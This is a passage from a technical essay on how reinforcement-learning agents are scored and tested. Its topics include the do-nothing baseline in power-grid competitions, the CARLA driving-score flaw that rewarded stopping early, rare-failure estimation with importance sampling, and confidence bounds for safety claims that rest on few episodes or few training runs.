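The do-nothing agent typically lasts 229 steps, or about 19 hours. The greedy agent lasts 1,014 steps, or about three and a half days, but it needs no skill to survive much of the first day. Setting the do-nothing agent's score to 0 removes this unskilled survival from the greedy agent's score. If a paper reported only the 1,014 steps, readers couldn't tell how much of that survival was due to the agent.

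The last column is the median of the per-scenario medians. By this measure, the do-nothing agent lasts 32 hours, and SeniorFix moves ahead of TopoAgent.

In some scenarios, an agent that does nothing survives to the end. In *0 Score Issue*, a forum thread from the practice competition, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that had survived an entire scenario scored 0. An organiser replied that a do-nothing agent survived it too, and that the entrant's agent had not reduced the operating cost. The scoring code drops the 80-point anchor in such scenarios, so an agent can earn points only by running the grid more cheaply. It can still lose up to 100 points by causing a blackout, which makes these scenarios a good test of whether an agent damages a grid that would have survived without intervention.

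The code identifies these scenarios by checking whether the do-nothing agent's cost exactly equals that of a reference agent, which reconnects lines on a grid where overloads never disconnect anything. If the do-nothing agent finishes at a slightly higher cost, the range from 0 to 80 points covers only that small difference, so two agents that both finish could receive very different scores.

### What the scaling hides

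The same survival time can earn very different scores, depending on how long the do-nothing agent lasts. These are the approximate scores from the formula above, for a week of 2,016 steps:

| Steps survived by the agent | Do-nothing fails at step 200 | Do-nothing fails at step 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | −44 |
| 1,900 | 75 | 37 |

Small differences in survival time can also change the score a lot near the do-nothing anchor. If the do-nothing agent fails at step 15, an agent that fails at step 12 scores −20. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that agents could lose up to 20 points over a few steps and that the scale around 0 was sometimes too harsh.

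An average score over scenarios doesn't show how often an agent fails. Suppose the do-nothing agent always fails at step 504, a quarter of the way through the week. An agent that fails at step 1,900 in every scenario scores about 74. An agent that completes 20 of the 24 scenarios and matches the do-nothing agent in the other four scores about 67. The first agent ranks higher, even though its survival rate is 0% and the second agent's is 83%. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, point out that completing a scenario always scores better than failing it, but this is guaranteed only within a single scenario, not for an average over several.

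A policy that only reconnects power lines, like one that does nothing, requires no learning. This baseline scored 25.75 in an earlier 2020 competition without an opponent, and 10.76 in the NeurIPS edition, which had one. An entrant that scores 25 in the earlier competition has clearly beaten the do-nothing agent, but may have learned nothing more useful than reconnecting lines.

The published rankings can also omit poor results. For the earlier 2020 competition, the L2RPN website lists only the rule-abiding entrants who scored above 0, meaning they beat the do-nothing agent. Readers can't tell how many entrants did worse than leaving the grid alone.

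### What the winners achieved

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks of the NeurIPS edition, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The runners-up scored 46.89 and 49.32. In the robustness track, every agent failed in nine of the 24 weeks, so the winner completed at most 15, a survival rate of at most 62.5%. If the winner earned no points for efficiency, completing 15 weeks would have contributed 15 × 80/24 = 50 points to its average, and the other 9.26 must have come from outlasting the do-nothing agent in weeks that still ended in a blackout.

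Marot and colleagues describe some of the winner's action sequences as superhuman, because human operators find it hard to plan combinations of more than three actions. In one of the hardest weeks, the agent survived an attack that defeated all the other agents, then failed after a later attack that a human could probably have handled. They conclude that such an agent is better suited to assisting an operator than to running a grid alone.

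The runner-up in the adaptability track did not use machine learning. It simulated a fixed, ordered list of 200 actions and chose among them, finishing less than two points behind Baidu's trained agent. A similar system came fifth in the robustness track with 41.38, about 18 points behind the winner. These entries are needed to judge how much of a winning score required learning, because the do-nothing agent is too weak a baseline.

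### Acting only when lines are near overload

Successful agents leave the grid alone most of the time. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces this practice to an entry in the 2019 competition that acted only when the load on a line passed a threshold. All later solutions in the series used a similar threshold. The threshold works like the fixed medical rule that gives fluid only above a certain organ-failure score, except that a trained policy chooses the action once the load passes it.

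The winner of the robustness track made 299 substation changes over 24 weeks, or at most 48,384 steps. Even if it survived only half of those steps, it left the substations unchanged in nearly 99% of the steps it survived. For each of the top three agents, more than 70% of interventions were a single substation change, after which the agent went back to doing nothing.

A threshold rule therefore makes the do-nothing agent part of the agent under test. To measure the learned policy's contribution, evaluators should compare it with other ways of choosing an action once the same threshold is exceeded, such as random or greedy selection. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends the greedy agent for this comparison and says that an RL agent that comes close to it is usually quite good.

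### Survival without a do-nothing anchor

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that uses the same grid simulator but does not scale results by the do-nothing agent's performance. Each episode covers a month, or about 8,000 steps. The paper reports a "survival rate", the average fraction of the month that passes before a blackout. A value of 0.5 could mean that every episode failed halfway through or that half failed immediately and the rest finished. The share of episodes completed would distinguish the two.

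They trained standard algorithms with and without two rules based on operators' practice. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule also uses these calm periods to restore the grid's original layout. The table gives the fraction of the month survived by two of the algorithms, with 50 actions available:

| Grid | DQN | DQN, idle | DQN, recovery | PPO | PPO, idle | PPO, recovery |
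|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, adding the idle rule to DQN raised its score by 0.79, somewhat more than the 0.67 gained by switching from DQN to PPO. More experience does not explain the advantage of the versions with rules, since they trained for fewer steps. Every method had the same 48-hour limit, and the recovery rule takes time to compute.

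The main results have no row for an agent that always does nothing. If such an agent survived 0.15 of the month on the 118-substation grid, PPO alone would have done worse than that agent, and doing nothing would account for most of the 0.18 that PPO reached with the recovery rule. If the inactive agent survived only 0.02, all the methods would have learned something useful.

The 2022 competition provides a rough do-nothing baseline for the last grid in the table, because its grid had the same numbers of lines, generators and loads. The do-nothing agent survived a median of 229 steps there, or about 0.03 of an RL2Grid month. By this measure, PPO's 0.04 is hardly better than doing nothing, while its 0.28 with the recovery rule is a real improvement. However, this compares a median with a mean, and Marchesini and colleagues changed the environments, so it cannot replace running the do-nothing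 agent on the benchmark itself.

Other studies report raw survival times and plot the do-nothing agent's for comparison. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports the mean number of steps survived, with the do-nothing and greedy agents as reference lines. On a five-substation grid without an opponent, every agent except the do-nothing one performed perfectly, so the study uses that grid only to check that the code works. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) shows each agent's survival time, including the do-nothing agent's, in each of the 24 robustness scenarios. Readers can then see which scenarios were easy, which they could not tell from the average score.

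RL2Grid also has two versions that report safety separately from reward. One assigns a cost when demand is unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated, with a cost limit of zero. Either event also ends the episode, so meeting the limit means never having a blackout. The other version counts overloaded and automatically disconnected lines and limits their total. Marchesini and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on both versions, using the smallest grid. It controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded the limits, and had worse overloads than the unconstrained agents.

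### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for programs that drive a car along set routes. Its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of the route completed times an infraction penalty. A program that does nothing scores 0 here too, without any rescaling, because a parked car completes 0% of its route, even if it commits no infractions.

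The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle scores 60, and one that finishes after hitting two scores 36.

Multiplying progress by safety was meant to reward both, but it can give a car a higher score for stopping early than for finishing the route. Suppose a car would hit four vehicles over a whole route, at evenly spaced intervals. If it finishes, it scores 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 of the maximum. If it stops after 49% of the route, it has had about two collisions on average and scores about 0.18, almost 40% more.

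In general, suppose a car would commit m infractions over the whole route, each with factor p, and stops after completing a fraction x. If penalties build up smoothly along the way, its score and the derivative of that score are

$$S(x)=x\,p^{mx},\qquad S'(x)=p^{mx}\left(1-mx\ln\frac1p\right).$$

The derivative is zero at

$$x^*=\frac{1}{m\ln(1/p)}.$$

If x* is 1 or more, the car should finish the route. Otherwise, it should stop at x*, by which point it has committed mx* = 1/ln(1/p) infractions, a number that does not depend on m. For collisions with vehicles this is 1.96, so a car that would have more than about two such collisions over the full route scores higher by stopping early. The penalty at the best stopping point is always 1/e ≈ 0.37.

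Real collisions are separate events. If the four come at exactly 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the route, stopping just before the second gives the best score, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate, the expected score is x·e^(−mx(1−p)). It is highest when the car stops at 62.5% of the route, where it is 0.23, compared with 0.20 for finishing. Stopping early still raises the score in both cases, although the gain and the best stopping point differ.

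Among cars that stop at their best point, the score is still informative because it equals x*/e, so a car with half the infraction rate scores twice as much. The ranking would then reflect how safely each car drives over the first part of a route, but not whether it can complete the route. It would also place cars that keep driving past their best point below equally good cars that stop there.

### Entrants who stopped early

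Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, derived this flaw and described how they used it in their own entry. They combine all infractions into a coefficient I, the factor by which the penalty shrinks on average with each kilometre. For a route of L kilometres, the driving score is about 100x·I^(xL), with its maximum at

$$x^*=\frac{1}{L\ln(1/I)}.$$

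The routes average 10.3 km, so stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. For their driving program, TF++, they estimated I at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. They set the car's target speed to zero a little later, after 1.5 km, because both numbers were estimates. The entry came second in its track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge.

The other leading entries on the test server completed at most 18.1% of their routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not. A car that gets stuck would also complete little of its route, so low completion alone does not show that an entry stopped deliberately.

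They also tested early stopping on 20 long validation routes. PDM-Lite is the rule-based driver that supplied TF++'s training data.

| Program | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, trained on all towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TF++, trained on all towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TF++, test town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
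| TF++, test town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | No | 92.35% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

Stopping early raised one version's score more than fivefold without improving its driving. The version trained on all towns scored slightly lower than the other when both drove on, but clearly higher when both stopped early.

The driving score is calculated by multiplying the two measures on each route and then averaging the results, so it isn't the product of the two averages beside it. In the top row, that product would be 68.53 × 0.04 ≈ 2.7, while the driving score is 0.96. The difference arises when a car collects more infractions on the routes where it gets further.

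Route length has a similar effect. On short routes with one traffic scenario each, a basic version of TF++ completed 99% of the distance and scored 85. On the long routes in the same town, which average 12.39 km and contain around 100 scenarios, even the full version scored only about 1 when it kept driving. The short-route test left out penalties for driving too slowly, but most of the gap comes from multiplying penalties over a much longer route.

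### The proposed correction and the new rule

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the total penalty with the coefficient I, which makes the score approximately 100xI. If the infraction rate is the same throughout the route, I does not change with distance, so the score rises in proportion to the distance covered. With harsher penalty factors to keep scores from rising too much, and based on the products of the published averages, the version trained on all towns would score roughly 4.8 if it drove on and 2.1 if it stopped early.

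CARLA announced a different correction in Leaderboard 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. Its notice explains that participants had worked out over time that they could score highly by ending a route early, which went against the purpose of the competition. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty for a route is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j. The coefficient c_j is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object and 0.4 for running a red light. The notice calls this a linear penalty, although only the denominator is linear in the number of infractions.

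With m evenly spread infractions of one type, the score after a fraction x is

$$S(x)=\frac{x}{1+cmx},\qquad S'(x)=\frac{1}{(1+cmx)^2}>0.$$

The score therefore always rises with distance. The car with four vehicle collisions now scores 0.26 for finishing the route and 0.21 for stopping at 49% of it. Its score for finishing has doubled from 0.13 although its driving is the same, and CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

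Both corrections depend on infractions being spread evenly. Suppose the same four collisions all happen in the second half of a 10 km route. Under CARLA's new rule, the car scores 0.50 if it stops halfway and 0.26 if it finishes. Under the correction proposed by Zimmerlin and colleagues, finishing scores 0.6^0.4 ≈ 0.82 with the original factors. But in their experiment they reduced the factor for hitting a vehicle to 0.12, which would lower the score for finishing to 0.43 and make stopping halfway better again. A program that can recognise the difficult part of a route may therefore still score higher by stopping before it.

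The new rule also treats a collision as equivalent to some amount of lost progress. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that drives half the route without an infraction. Hitting a second pedestrian lowers the score by another 17 points and a third by only 8, so further harm is penalized less when a car has already done badly. The old rule had this property too, with scores of 50, 25 and 12.5 for one, two and three pedestrians.

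### The case for a single score

Despite these faults, a competition needs some way to rank its entrants. Serré and colleagues designed the 2022 power-grid competition around the requirement that each agent receive a single real-number score. When reward and safety are reported separately, often one agent earns more reward while another is safer, which is acceptable in a research paper but does not determine who wins a prize.

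A single score also limits selective reporting, provided that the organisers fix it before they see the results. An entrant who does badly on it cannot report survival time or the mean of the successful episodes instead. By contrast, the researchers who proposed SB-TRPO compared it with other methods using a 50% safety bar they had chosen themselves, and this bar put it first on two tasks. The power-grid organisers ran the submitted code themselves on hidden scenarios and used different scenarios for practice and for the final ranking. One team that did well in practice lost 10 points in the final test because it had overfitted to the practice scenarios.

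The disadvantage of a fixed formula is that entrants can optimise for its mistakes too. Zimmerlin and colleagues stopped their car early because they thought they had to in order to stay competitive, even though they considered the incentive counterproductive. Organisers can reduce this risk by testing a formula on simple policies before the competition opens. For CARLA, they could have tested a car that parks and one that drives normally for a fixed distance and then stops. The second test would have revealed the flaw.

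Organisers can also rank by one score and publish its components. CARLA reports route completion and the number of each type of infraction per kilometre alongside the driving score. Zimmerlin and colleagues inferred from the low completion figures that other leading entries were stopping early. The power-grid organisers also gave participants their survival time in each scenario, which distinguishes an agent that fails late in every scenario from one that usually finishes.

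## Rare failures and few training runs: how much testing a claim needs

A driving score or a survival rate can only count the failures that happen during the test. If an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, it will probably get through 1,000 test episodes without a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how misleading such a clean record can be, using two kinds of trained agent. One drives a simulated car on tracks that change shape between episodes, and it fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a simulated humanoid standing, and it fails if the humanoid falls.

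The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but an evaluator who ran another 300,000 random tests would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing in total, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not distinguish between them. Longer tests of 160,000 episodes per version found failures in all but two, so at least 34 of the 36 versions with no failures in the first test do fail.

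### Choosing test situations with a failure predictor

A tester can save effort by starting episodes in the situations most likely to cause a failure. A program could learn to recognise these situations from the agent's past failures, but a reliable agent provides very few examples. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. Their predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation (the shape of the track or the robot's pose), how far training had progressed and, where training added random noise to the agent's actions, the amount of noise.

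Each search for a failure draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. This works because a prediction takes almost no compute compared with running an episode. The table gives medians over five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Episodes to a failure, random tests | Episodes to a failure, predictor | Reduction |
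|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the humanoid from the poses that had made it fall during training. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one agent the method found none. An agent can learn to handle the particular poses it fell from and still fall from others.

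### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Finding a failure proves that the agent can fail but not how often it does. The predictor deliberately picks difficult situations, so the share of failures in its tests is far too high. Importance sampling corrects for this with weights, much as the AI Clinician's developers did with patient records. If P(x) is the normal probability of starting situation x, Q(x) is its probability in the test, and c_i is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

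$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose one starting pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the robot falls in 10% of episodes that start from an awkward pose and in no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a random test of 1,000 episodes will probably contain no falls. If the tester instead starts half of the 1,000 episodes from awkward poses and the rest from random poses, about 50 will end in a fall. Awkward poses are about 500 times as common in this test as in normal use, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 50/500 = 0.1 failures per 1,000 episodes, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 500,000 episodes to produce 50 falls.

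Uesato and colleagues choose each situation with probability proportional to its normal probability times the square root of its predicted risk. They prove that this gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

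If the predictor misses one of them, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a second kind of pose is as rare and as dangerous as the awkward ones, but the predictor does not recognise it. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. These poses turn up only in the random half of the test, where the chance of seeing at least one fall from them is about 5%. In the other 95% of tests, the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If such a fall occurs, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, about ten times the true rate.

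The method therefore depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous situation. They also suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the random tests' result if they produce several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

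### Rare-failure estimates since 2025

Recent studies use the same weighting but choose the tests in different ways. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies it to Go2, a four-legged robot whose baseline policy fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 2,800 episodes for one failure and 280,000 for 100. At this rate, a test of 50 episodes on the real robot would produce 0.018 failures on average, and about 98% of such tests would produce none. The paper's estimate of a handful of failures in 50 episodes is therefore too high.

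*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses importance sampling to bound the probability of failure over a set of starting states. It always draws some tests from the ordinary distribution, which limits how large the weights can get. In the example with awkward poses, half the tests came from the ordinary distribution, so no weight could exceed 2.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same precaution to language models that answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly. Its method samples questions, identifies the ones the model gets wrong, shifts the next sample towards similar questions, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out this procedure for the humanoid because an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes provides too few failures to start from. The procedure is more practical for the language models because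 their failures are concentrated in small parts of the question space.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a language-model agent fails across its possible responses to a fixed prompt. It calls the problem of the missed pose "under-coverage" and seeks a way to sample responses that makes every kind of failure more likely by a similar factor.

### What zero observed deaths permit

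Without such a predictor, an evaluator has to work out what a clean record in random tests can support. If each episode independently ends in death with probability p, the chance of no deaths in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the death rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

| Episodes without a death | 95% upper bound on the death rate |
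|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

An agent that dies in a quarter of its episodes will survive all ten episodes of a test about once in twenty attempts. The language models that crossed the island gridworld 100 times almost certainly never drowned in those crossings, but their true drowning rate could still be nearly 3%.

The same formula gives the number of death-free episodes needed to support a claim. An evaluator needs 299 to claim a death rate of at most 1%, and 2,995 to claim at most 0.1%. Showing that an agent is as reliable as the median humanoid would take about 330,000.

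When there are some deaths, the exact upper bound is the death rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. One death in 1,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.47%, and two give 0.63%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this bound to decide whether to deploy a policy. The evaluator chooses a confidence level and a maximum failure rate, and approves the policy only if the upper bound is no higher than that maximum. The confidence level accounts for chance in the test results, and the maximum rate is the risk the user accepts.

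The evaluator has to fix the number of episodes before the test. Supporting a claim that the death rate is at most 1% takes 299 episodes if the test allows no deaths, and 473 if it allows one. Suppose the evaluator plans 299 episodes, sees one death, and then extends the test to 473. An agent with a true death rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Testing many agents and reporting only one that never died causes a larger error. An agent that dies in 3% of episodes has about a 4.8% chance of surviving 100 episodes in a row. If a developer tests 20 such agents for 100 episodes each, there is a 62% chance that at least one will survive them all.

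### Comparing two fairly safe agents

Telling two reliable agents apart takes even more episodes than showing that one of them is reliable. Suppose two agents have death rates p₁ and p₂. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The number of episodes needed for each agent is approximately

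$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For survival rates of 99% and 99.5%, the death rates are 0.01 and 0.005, and n is about 4,700 episodes per agent. One agent would die about 47 times and the other about 23. For comparison, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, puts the number of trials needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one at about 356 per policy.

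With only 100 episodes each, the agent with twice the death rate will have no more deaths than the other about 53% of the time. Ranking two such agents by survival rate after 100 episodes is therefore little better than tossing a coin to pick the safer one.

### Episodes and training runs

All these calculations assume that episodes are independent. This can be reasonable for one trained agent if each episode starts from a fresh random situation. It often isn't reasonable on physical robots, because trials can share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation, as *Physical AI* notes. Even when the assumption holds for one agent, episodes from a single training run all come from the same learned policy, so they are not independent evidence about the algorithm.

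Suppose a researcher trains an algorithm ten times and tests each agent for 1,000 episodes. Eight agents never die, and two die in 40% of their episodes. The mean death rate is 8%. Someone who pools the 10,000 episodes would calculate a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{10{,}000}}\approx0.27\text{ percentage points.}$$

The standard deviation between the ten runs is 16.9 points. If the run is the unit, the standard error is therefore

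$$\frac{16.9}{\sqrt{10}}\approx5.3\text{ percentage points,}$$

about 20 times as large. For estimating the algorithm's average death rate, the 10,000 episodes are worth about as much as 26 independent ones.

Testing each agent for a million episodes would leave the standard error at 5.3 points, because it would only measure the same ten policies more precisely. If one training run in five is bad, 100 runs with 100 test episodes each would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points while keeping the total at 10,000 episodes. This is often impractical, since training usually takes far more compute than testing.

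Whether to count episodes or training runs depends on the claim. A user who wants to deploy one of the eight good agents can rely on that agent's 1,000 episodes, which give an upper bound of 0.30% on its failure rate. Someone who plans to train a new agent with the same algorithm needs to know how often training goes wrong. Two bad runs out of ten give an exact two-sided 95% interval of 2.5% to 56% for that rate.

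The zero-failure formula also applies to training runs. If ten runs all produce safe agents, the chance that the next will be bad could still be as high as 25.9%. With five runs the bound is 45%, and with the three runs per task used in Safety Gym it is 63%. *CRAX* describes the gains beyond five runs as small, but those gains concern the average score and provide little evidence about rare bad runs.

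On physical robots, even three training runs take a lot of robot time. *SEVI* (2026) trained each of its methods in three separate three-hour sessions on a task in which a robot inserts a USB plug. It counted unsafe events throughout the sessions and tested each final policy 50 times. It correctly treats each session as one sample when reporting variation. But if a final policy had no failures in its 50 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 5.8%, and three good sessions would be only weak evidence that a fourth would go well.

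### What re-analysis did to the Atari rankings

Research on ordinary performance also suffers from having few training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem using Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent learns each of 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five training runs per game. Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Papers usually compared algorithms by their median score across the games.

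Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, then drew small sets of these runs to see what researchers with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm OTR ranked above DER in the published figures, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over a competing algorithm.

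Another ranking, which put the algorithm CURL above DER, arose because the two were evaluated differently. CURL's published scores were the highest of ten evaluations during training, and such a maximum is biased upwards, like the highest of the AI Clinician's 500 estimates. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

They found similar problems on other benchmarks. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On the game benchmark Procgen, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating another that it had supposedly surpassed.

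### The interquartile mean, bootstrap intervals and performance profiles

The interquartile mean is one of three tools that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for comparisons with few runs. It pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. On one Atari game, for example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level. The median ignores extremes too, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean also varies less between experiments than the median.

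The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on which runs happened to take place. For each game, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the statistic from these runs and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. To compare two algorithms, the researcher should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

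With 26 games, these intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. Safety experiments often concern a single task, so they are closer to the single-game case.

The bootstrap has another weakness when failures are rare. If none of ten runs contains a death, no resampled set can contain one either, and the interval for the death rate runs from 0 to 0. The exact bound from zero failures is more informative here.

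A performance profile avoids reducing the results to one number. For every possible score τ, it shows the share of runs that scored higher. With M tasks, N runs per task and a score x_{m,n} for each run, this is

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac1{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau].$$

As with reward–cost frontiers, one algorithm is better at every level only if its curve stays above the other's.

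### Why the interquartile mean can hide deaths

The interquartile mean is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adopts it for Atari because a small number of runs with unusually high scores can make an agent's typical performance look better than it is. For death rates, however, the extreme runs are the ones a safety evaluation is meant to find. In the example with ten runs, dropping the top quarter removes both dangerous agents. The interquartile mean of the death rate is 0%, while the worst run has 40%. (The gridworld results from 2017 had a similar problem, since Leike and colleagues dropped the worst five of 20 runs.)

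A bootstrap interval would give some warning. Some resampled sets contain three or more dangerous runs, too many for the trimming to remove, so the 95% interval for the interquartile mean extends from 0 to 20%, even though the estimate itself is 0%. A profile of death rates shows the problem more clearly. The share of runs above the threshold stays at 20% for every threshold from 0 to just under 40%, so a fifth of the runs have death rates of about 40% or more, and the rest have no deaths.

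Other measures describe the worst results directly. Agarwal and colleagues mention the mean of the lowest quarter of scores for judging progress on difficult tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting the worst case and the mean of the worst outcomes when safety matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run, the mean of the worst fifth and the share of runs above a chosen threshold, along with the ordinary mean. In the example, the worst run and the worst fifth both have a death rate of 40%.

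A worst-run figure depends heavily on the number of runs. If each training run has a one-in-five chance of being bad, there is a 51% chance that none of three runs will be bad, but only an 11% chance that none of ten will be. A method tested with ten runs can therefore look worse than an equally dangerous one tested with three, because ten runs are more likely to include a bad one. Worst runs are comparable only when every method has the same number of runs.

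### A worked report from June 2026

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines several of these measures. Its method, PS2, keeps a learned backup policy that can bring a robot back to a small region known to be safe. At each step, PS2 replaces the agent's proposed action with the nearest one that keeps this return possible. A theorem guarantees safety if the model of the robot is exact, the robot starts where the backup policy works, and the controller acts often enough.

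In one of their tasks, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to fly a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, although the ceiling is at 3 metres. The reference path is deliberately unsafe, so an agent that follows it perfectly breaks the constraint. The table shows PS2 and five of the seven other methods.

| Method | Position error (m) | Safe episodes | Interquartile mean of safety per run | Worst run | Largest violation (m) |
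|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 1.00 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 0% | 0.62 |
| SAC, large penalty | 1.14 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.004 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.94 | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% | 1.79 |
| CPO | 10.62 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% | 2.41 |
| MPS | 1.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| PS2 | 0.59 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Every method has ten training runs from the same ten seeds. This stops the researchers from giving one method more attempts than another or choosing lucky seeds for it. But sharing seeds does not make the comparison fully paired. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of results, because some of the randomness comes from the hardware and software.

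Within each run, Yun and colleagues periodically test the agent on ten episodes and use the results to choose one checkpoint, a saved version of the policy. This avoids judging a method by its final checkpoint, which may happen to be poor. Uesato and colleagues, for example, had found that the humanoid's reliability did not rise steadily during training.

They then test the chosen checkpoint on 1,000 further episodes, which protects against the error in CURL's scores. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each with a true death rate of 10% per episode. The chance that at least one survives all ten of its selection episodes is 98.6%, so the selected checkpoint would nearly always appear safe. In 1,000 new episodes, it would die about 100 times.

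Ten episodes are too few to find the safest checkpoint. A checkpoint with a 5% death rate survives all ten 60% of the time, and one with a 1% death rate does so 90% of the time. The new episodes measure the chosen checkpoint fairly, but they can't improve the choice. The results also describe training followed by selection, so an agent trained without the selection step may be less safe.

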